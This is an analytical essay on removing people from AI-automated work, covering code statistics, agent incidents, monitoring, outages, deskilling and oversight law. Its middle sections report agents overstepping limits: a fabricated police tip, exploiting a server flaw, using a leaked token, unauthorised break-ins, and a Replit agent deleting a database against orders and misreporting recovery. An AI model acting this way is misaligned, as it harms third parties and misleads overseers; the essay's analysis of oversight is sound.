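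Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, disclosed in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Anthropic also reported in the filing that the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) applies the 90 percent figure only to Claude's own code, although a company's code includes much besides its model.

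The two numbers are hard to reconcile. If engineers and Claude together produced 45 times as much code as in 2024, and Claude wrote exactly 90 percent of it, the code engineers wrote by hand would still be 4.5 times everything produced in 2024, including code written with AI help. If engineers write no more by hand than they did then, Claude's share must be about 98 percent. So either the true share is well above 90 percent, or the filing counts contributions by something other than the amount of code. Neither number measures quality. But engineers probably can't check code the way they used to, because someone who wrote 50 lines a day in 2024 would now be responsible for more than 2,000.

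A second estimate covers research as well as code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways for the public to track how much of AI development AI does itself. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in each on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

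By this estimate, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. The rise is too large to be mostly rating error, but the exact percentage depends on how the company divides its work into tasks and how one Claude model judges another. Having staff rate a random sample of the same tasks would be a useful check.

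The AI laboratory Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. The original program had about 535,000 lines of code.

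| Measure | What it counts | What people may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 90 percent | Who wrote the code | Decide what to build, direct the agent, correct the result |
| Anthropic's 26 percent | Work that AI mostly did from a high-level instruction | Supervise |
| Google DeepMind's 88 percent | Code changes that needed a human to steer or contribute | Possibly approve the other 12 percent |
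| Sumner's 11 days | The duration of one project | Supervise throughout |

Anthropic's 90 percent and Google DeepMind's 88 percent could both be true of the same company, though they seem contradictory, because an engineer can steer a change without writing any of the code. Translating a program also suits an agent, because the old version defines what the new one should do and engineers can compare the two. None of these measures shows what would have gone wrong if the remaining people had left.

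### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. It had invented the sighting, and the page contained no description of a killer.

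The people who designed the test could have prevented the false tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit "anything destructive", but didn't forbid submitting forms. A human tester with the same instructions might also have submitted some forms, but would very probably have known not to pose as a witness to a murder.

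A spam filter stopped Claude's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder, and nobody at the police department read it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and the police learned of it on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic had started reviewing old test records in July, but it reviewed cybersecurity tests first and left the tests it considered less risky until last.

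Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the police credited their human-review safeguards with limiting the damage from the false tip. Reviewers might well have caught the tip, since its name and contact fields were blank, but a fairly ordinary automated filter kept it from doing harm before any reviewer could act. People had failed to prevent the tip and then missed it for ten weeks.

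### Agents that work around obstacles

The police tip is one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In another, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used the script to read its own source code, and found a flaw that let it run commands on the server. In a third case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. It did this while working on an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, so having a person in charge was not enough to prevent it.

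Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Persistence looks a lot like the adaptive capacity that proponents of the resource view value in operators. Airline crews who couldn't program their flight computer correctly also found another way to do the job. The agents adapted well enough to finish their tasks but ignored limits that most employees would have understood without being told, so adaptive capacity doesn't necessarily make an agent safer.

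Some mistakes were more ordinary. Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step, but several times Claude submitted the form because it expected another confirmation page. People make this mistake too. As with the identical levers in the B-17, a better design would help, such as a test form that isn't connected to a real office. Novaknown also relays a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

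Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. That seems accurate, but outcome bias could make the behaviour look safer than it was. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist, even though Claude would have done the same thing.

Anthropic then built software to block such actions, and the software stopped all the described cases when tested on them. This test was necessary but weak, because the engineers already knew what the software had to catch. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Disconnecting the agents removes the hazard, so it protects outsiders even from behaviour nobody has anticipated. But an agent that has to book a flight or answer customers needs a live connection.

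### Searching the records of agents' work

Anthropic's earlier cybersecurity incidents are better evidence of how well people and machines find such problems. In four tests, all built by the same outside partner, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The people running the tests had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

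Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the incidents. The company first used an AI agent to search for relevant records and scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts, which are logs of what a model wrote and did, and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed these transcripts only in August, while assembling material for a review by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

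Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have about a 6 percent chance of catching all four, and the engineers already knew what these four looked like.

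The break-in rate should be calculated from the tests in which Claude had accidental access to the internet and a reason to attack something. Four incidents would be a rate of one in ten if there were 40 such tests, but one in 10,000 if there were 40,000. Dividing the four incidents by all 481 million transcripts gives about one in 120 million, which is far too low. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so Claude had little opportunity to break into anything.

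Automated monitors also do most of the daily checking. IT之家 reports that one system examines agents' actions before they happen and can block them. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers.

The reviewers still matter, since they receive the 50 that the system ranks as most urgent. Engineers may also notice mistakes in their own agents' work, which these counts don't include. But the counts can't show how many of the 21,000 blocked actions were dangerous, or how many dangerous actions the monitors allowed. To estimate the second number, people would have to read a random sample of the decisions that the monitors allowed. If they read 3,000 and found nothing wrong, the true rate of bad decisions would probably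 be below one in 1,000. Among a billion decisions, that could still mean nearly a million bad ones.

### Software outages

Software engineers have a longer record of automation going wrong. The VOID is a public database of reports that companies have written about their outages. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (2024), Courtney Nash, who leads the project, classified what automation had done in the outages where it played a part. It sometimes detected the problem or helped to fix it, but it also caused outages, made them worse and hindered the people trying to end them. The same system could do several of these things in one outage. People had to step in to resolve about three-quarters of these outages.

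According to Amazon Web Services, an outage in October 2025 began while two copies of a program were updating the internet addresses of a database service. One copy was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the service with no address. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers corrected it by hand, and restoring the addresses took about two and a half hours.

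The three-quarters figure has the same weakness as the 94 percent figure for car crashes, but it makes people look better rather than worse. When a program crashes and another program restarts it within a second, nobody writes a report. Suppose automation fixes 990 of every 1,000 faults without a report, the other ten become reported outages, and people resolve seven or eight of those. People would have resolved about three-quarters of the reported outages but less than 1 percent of the faults. They would still be essential, because without them those seven or eight outages would last much longer.

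Nash's study mostly concerns conventional automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote. AI agents can cause less predictable outages. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him that the data could not be restored. That claim was easy to check, and Lemkin recovered the data by trying anyway. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones to limit the damage from future mistakes by agents.

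### Companies that hired people again

A company that replaces staff with AI and then rehires them has run something like an experiment in removing people. The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that concentrating on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again but kept the assistant.

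In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs because an automated voice system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The employees' union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime to handle them. In August the bank apologised and let all 45 employees keep their jobs. The bank had evidently misjudged how much work was left, but calls can rise for reasons unrelated to the voice system, so this is weak evidence about how well the system worked.

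Other companies have made much bigger cuts without a similar reversal. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had let the company cut its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce moved some of the affected staff to other jobs. The company sells AI agents, which gives Benioff a reason to describe the change as a success.

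These cases are mostly about service and cost. For work where mistakes can injure someone, the number of companies that rehired workers is a poor substitute for the number of mistakes. A company may keep an AI system that gives somewhat worse answers because it is much cheaper, and the customers who get those answers may never find out. A company may also rehire because customers dislike talking to a machine, even if the machine's answers are correct.

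News coverage biases the sample further. Reporters cover a chief executive who admits that an AI plan failed, or one who cuts 4,000 jobs, but usually not a company that replaces 20 people and carries on as before. Researchers would need to choose companies when the companies announce the replacement, follow all of them for a year or two, and record service quality as well as headcount.

### The school strike in Minab

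During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. This is the most serious recent case in which people have blamed AI, and one of the least settled. The US military was using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to help select targets. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

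Press accounts citing US officials attribute the Minab strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

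Both accounts could be correct. If a database still listed the school as a military building, the software could have worked as designed and still recommended the wrong target, with the outdated entry as a latent condition. If officers disregarded a warning that the building was a school, people also missed a chance to prevent the strike. And if officers approved the target because they trusted the system too much, the human check failed partly because of the automation. Since all three could have happened, asking whether the cause was AI or human error is unlikely to explain much.

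The system reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A human decision is a safeguard only if the person has the time and information to reject a bad target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams shared the work equally and did nothing else, each would have had about 29 minutes per target, which might be enough to look at a recent photograph. Two teams would have had less than three minutes per target.

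Investigators could settle much of this from records of how old the imagery was, what the system displayed, who received the warnings and how long each approval took. Until the Pentagon publishes records like these, the strike is a reason to examine human approval closely, but not good evidence that either the software or the officers were mainly responsible. It also can't show how many wrong targets officers rejected on other occasions, or how many the system helped them avoid.

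### Which events become public

Companies choose most of what outsiders know about their agents. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it disclosed how much code Claude writes, and the number makes its product look capable. False statements in a securities filing can have legal consequences, however, so the number deserves more trust than one in an advertisement. The incident reports are more convincing in one respect, because they make the company look worse. But Anthropic also decided which tests to review first, how to describe each case's severity and how much detail to leave out. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the accounts.

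Companies also differ in how they disclose incidents. Bot Mutiny summarises a report that Google's Gemini model guessed passwords to get into three real companies' websites during a security test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. These counts should not be used to rank the companies, because a company that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than one that waits for press enquiries. Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight laboratory Transluce, welcomed Anthropic's disclosures but thought they showed the need for independent verification.

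Anthropic has said it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could collect much better data on agents than researchers have on pilots, because a company can log nearly everything an agent does, including when nothing goes wrong. The evaluators could take every case in which an agent met a blocked page or a missing permission, and count how often it stopped, asked for help or found a way around. They could then check what its human supervisors did next, and replay the same cases with nobody there to answer the agent.

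## What a decision to remove people from AI-automated work must weigh

Suppose a company pays 100,000 supplier invoices a month. Clerks used to do all of this work by hand. Now an AI agent reads each invoice, matches it to an order and prepares the payment, and a clerk approves it. The company has already removed people from the task. If it stops asking clerks to approve payments, it also removes them from supervision. If it then lets the clerks go, and nobody else knows how to pay a supplier without the agent, it has also removed the people it would need to recover when the agent fails.

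A company can take one of these steps without taking the next. Waymo took the driver out of the car but kept staff who respond to the cars' requests for help and collect stuck vehicles. Supervision also has several levels. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between people who can correct a single output in real time, people who look for patterns across many outputs and redesign or retrain the system, and compliance officers who enforce laws and contracts. The invoice company could drop real-time approval and keep the other levels. It could also reverse that decision within a day, as long as it still employed the clerks.

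### Arguments for removing people

People are slow. At two minutes per invoice, the clerks spend more than 3,300 hours a month on approvals. People are also inconsistent. The bail judges, for example, released fewer defendants after hearing an unrelated violent case.

A reviewer who hardly looks can be worse than none, because managers may spend less on other safeguards if they believe someone is checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human approval of every decision the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping at high volume. Gaube and colleagues are most worried about oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

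A good automated record should also count. If the agent has made fewer mistakes than clerks over millions of similar invoices, a company that still insists on clerks needs a reason, such as concern about conditions the record doesn't cover.

### Arguments for keeping people

Consistency makes software attractive, but it also means every copy of a model can make the same mistake. A clerk who misreads a decimal comma makes one wrong payment, whereas an agent that starts misreading decimal commas after an update does so on every invoice that has one, in every office that uses the agent.

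Test data may also lack rare conditions. A random set of 1,000 invoices, for example, may well contain no forged bank account number. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) claims that most accidents are "edge-cases", combinations of circumstances that designers could not anticipate. That seems too strong for road accidents, where a driver has usually failed to notice something ordinary.

The third argument is that people lose skills they don't use. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them this practice. Bainbridge made the same point about plant operators in 1983, and researchers have begun to test whether it holds for AI.

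### How much skill people lose

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants fraction problems. In the second experiment, 308 people had an AI assistant that already had the answers, and 277 worked without it. After 11 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more. The AI group solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for the other group. An earlier experiment found a bigger gap, 57 against 74 percent, but its rules for excluding participants may have left more weak participants in the AI group.

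The loss was concentrated among people who had mostly asked the assistant for answers. They solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants who received feedback meant to make them think about their reliance on AI later performed close to a group that had never had AI, which gives some further support to the idea that the type of use matters.

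These experiments are good evidence that brief AI help can reduce what people do on their own immediately afterwards, but weaker evidence about professionals. Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes and nobody's pay depended on correct answers, so some participants may simply have stopped trying.

The evidence from experienced doctors is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 endoscopists in Poland. The endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI in the three months afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections: the patients differed between the two periods, nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, and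 detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was removed. Their detection rate did not clearly fall, although the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 percent. The AI hadn't helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it.

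Skill loss among experienced professionals is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain. Neither colonoscopy study measured how long a lost skill takes to rebuild, so the claim that lost skills return slowly is largely untested here. Regardless of how quickly skills return, a company that dismisses all its clerks will have to hire and train new ones to return the work to people.

### Who gets the blame

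Keeping a person in AI-automated work can serve a purpose other than safety. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The nearest operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The stall became so extreme that the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus knew about the icing problem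 and had begun replacing the sensors on this type of aircraft.

Within days of an Uber test car killing Elaine Herzberg, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later found that the software had misidentified Herzberg and that Uber's self-driving mode disabled the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car.

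Sometimes people blame the machine instead of the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that investigators had spent months on the case before it became public.

"Little control" fits some of these people better than others. The Air France pilots could have recovered by keeping the nose down, and the operators at Three Mile Island did turn off cooling that was working. Elish's cases also don't establish how often operators take undeserved blame. But they do give a company reason to check whether the people who sign off on work can prevent the errors in it. If its clerks have ten seconds per invoice and no access to the original order, they can't prevent many wrong payments, and their signatures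 mainly determine who gets blamed. The company should either give them the time and information to do the job or stop asking them to sign.

### Laws that require human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do. Green argued that such policies create a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors pass the blame to front-line staff. Green proposed that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review the case before the agency could go ahead.

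Replies to Green tend to accept much of the evidence but still support keeping a human overseer. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight can work if the overseer can change what the system does, knows enough about it and its situation, can control their own behaviour, and intends to do the job properly. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* questions European law's assumptions about human judgment but still calls oversight a necessary safeguard.

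The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County contradict the strongest version of Green's claim, because they compensated for many faulty scores. They met at least the first two of these conditions, since they could make their own decision and open the original records. Green's demand for evidence is harder to dispute, because an organisation can measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes and so has little excuse for assuming that they do.

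Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. With a few exceptions, such as some uses of remote biometric identification, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each output.

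Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for making awareness of automation bias mainly the provider's job, since the bias also depends on the context of use. A provider can warn a reviewer about the bias, but the employer decides how many cases the reviewer gets per hour.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. In 2026, legislators amended the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in a list of sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed areas include employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Paying suppliers is not a listed area, so the invoice company could stop human approval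 without breaching Article 14. Software that checks patients' medication could fall under the 2028 date if it counts as a medical device.

### The invoice company's four quantities

For the invoice company, an accident is a wrong payment that leaves its bank account. Four quantities from the removal model determine whether ending human approval would reduce such accidents. T includes the agent's own mistakes, because the agent makes them whether or not a clerk reviews the payment. The values are invented.

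| Quantity | What it counts | Main way to estimate it | Per 100,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Wrong payments that clerks start, for example by "correcting" a correct amount | Logs of clerks' changes | 30 |
| A | Wrong payments that software would start if it took over the clerks' corrections | Shadow operation | 10 |
| T | Faulty payments that reach the review stage | Logs of two separate checks | 400 |
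| s − a | Extra share of T that clerks stop, beyond what automatic checks stop alone | Planted faults | 0.94 − 0.90 = 0.04 |

With clerks, the company makes 30 + 400 × 0.06 = 54 wrong payments. Without them, it makes 10 + 400 × 0.10 = 50. Removing the clerks therefore results in four fewer wrong payments, because E − A is 20 and T(s − a) is 16.

To estimate E, the company can trace every payment that a clerk changed and count how many were later found to be wrong through a supplier's complaint or an audit. To estimate A, it can run the software alongside the clerks on the same disputed invoices, without letting it make payments, and later compare both sets of decisions with the right answers. This test can't show how fraudsters would behave once they learned that nobody was checking the invoices.

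T, the total number of faults, is harder to estimate because some faults go undetected. Suppose clerks review a month's invoices without seeing the software's warnings. The software flags 360 faulty payments, the clerks flag 240, and 224 are on both lists. If the two checks were independent, the total would be about 360 × 240 / 224 = 386. The true total in this example is 400. The estimate is too low because the clerks are more likely to miss faults that the software also misses.

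To measure s and a, the company can plant fake invoices with known faults and block their payment at the last step in case nobody notices. If it plants 500, it should expect about 20 that only the clerks catch, or 4 percent, with an uncertainty range of roughly 2.5 to 6 percent. The break-even gap of 20/400, or 5 percent, falls within that range, so even 500 planted faults would not show whether the true gap is above or below break-even.

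Staged withdrawal tests the combined effect of removing people. The company stops human approval for a random tenth of invoices, audits both groups in the same way, and expands the trial if the results are good. Telling 50 wrong payments from 54 would take about five million invoices in each group, but a large difference would appear quickly. As in the third phase of Pedersen and colleagues' trial, the company could also bring clerks back for a while and plant faults again to see whether the clerks still catch as many.

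### Errors that can't be undone or that repeat

So far, this section has given every faulty payment equal weight. Suppose 20 of the 400 faulty payments go to forged bank accounts. Each of these loses an average of $40,000 because the forger keeps the money, while an ordinary mistake costs about $100 because the supplier usually pays it back. Automatic checks alone miss five of the forgeries. Adding clerks, who cost $40 an hour, reduces that to one.

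| Arrangement | Ordinary wrong payments | Payments to forgers | Losses | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks approve every payment | 53 | 1 | $45,300 | $133,000 |
| Nobody approves payments | 45 | 5 | $204,500 | $0 |
| Clerks check only changed bank details | 45 | 1 | $44,500 | $6,700 |

Removing the clerks now looks like a mistake, even though it still reduces the number of wrong payments. But having them approve every invoice is wasteful. If clerks check only the 1,000 invoices a month with changed bank details, spending ten minutes on each and phoning the supplier, the company gets nearly all of the benefit for a twentieth of the cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly advises matching the type of oversight to the stakes. This approach works only if the software reliably detects changes to bank details. Where a mistake could kill a patient, the same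 reasoning favours human checks on more cases, provided that the checks catch enough of the fatal mistakes.

Correlated errors mainly make a good record weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the agent gets a new version every month and has gone two years, or 2.4 million payments, without a serious failure. If failures were independent, the failure rate would probably be below one in 800,000 payments. But if the danger is a bad update that spoils thousands of payments at once, the company has seen only 24 trials. Even if each update had a 5 percent chance of causing such a failure, there would be a 29 percent chance of going two years without one.

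A clerk can catch such failures without checking every invoice. If a bad update spoils 2,000 of the day's 5,000 payments, a clerk who compares ten random payments with the original invoices has a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one spoiled payment. The company would have to hold the payments until the clerk finished, which would also make an otherwise irreversible error reversible. Random checks are much less useful when the shared error is rare. If the agent and the automatic checks run on the same model, they may miss the same forgeries, and ten random invoices will almost never include one.

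The company has to keep paying its suppliers after it finds a bad update to the agent. Paying 5,000 invoices a day by hand, at ten minutes each, would take more than 100 clerks, and the company is unlikely to keep that many in reserve. If it can return to last month's version of the agent within a day, it may need to pay only the 200 most urgent invoices by hand, which five clerks could do if they still practise paying invoices that way.
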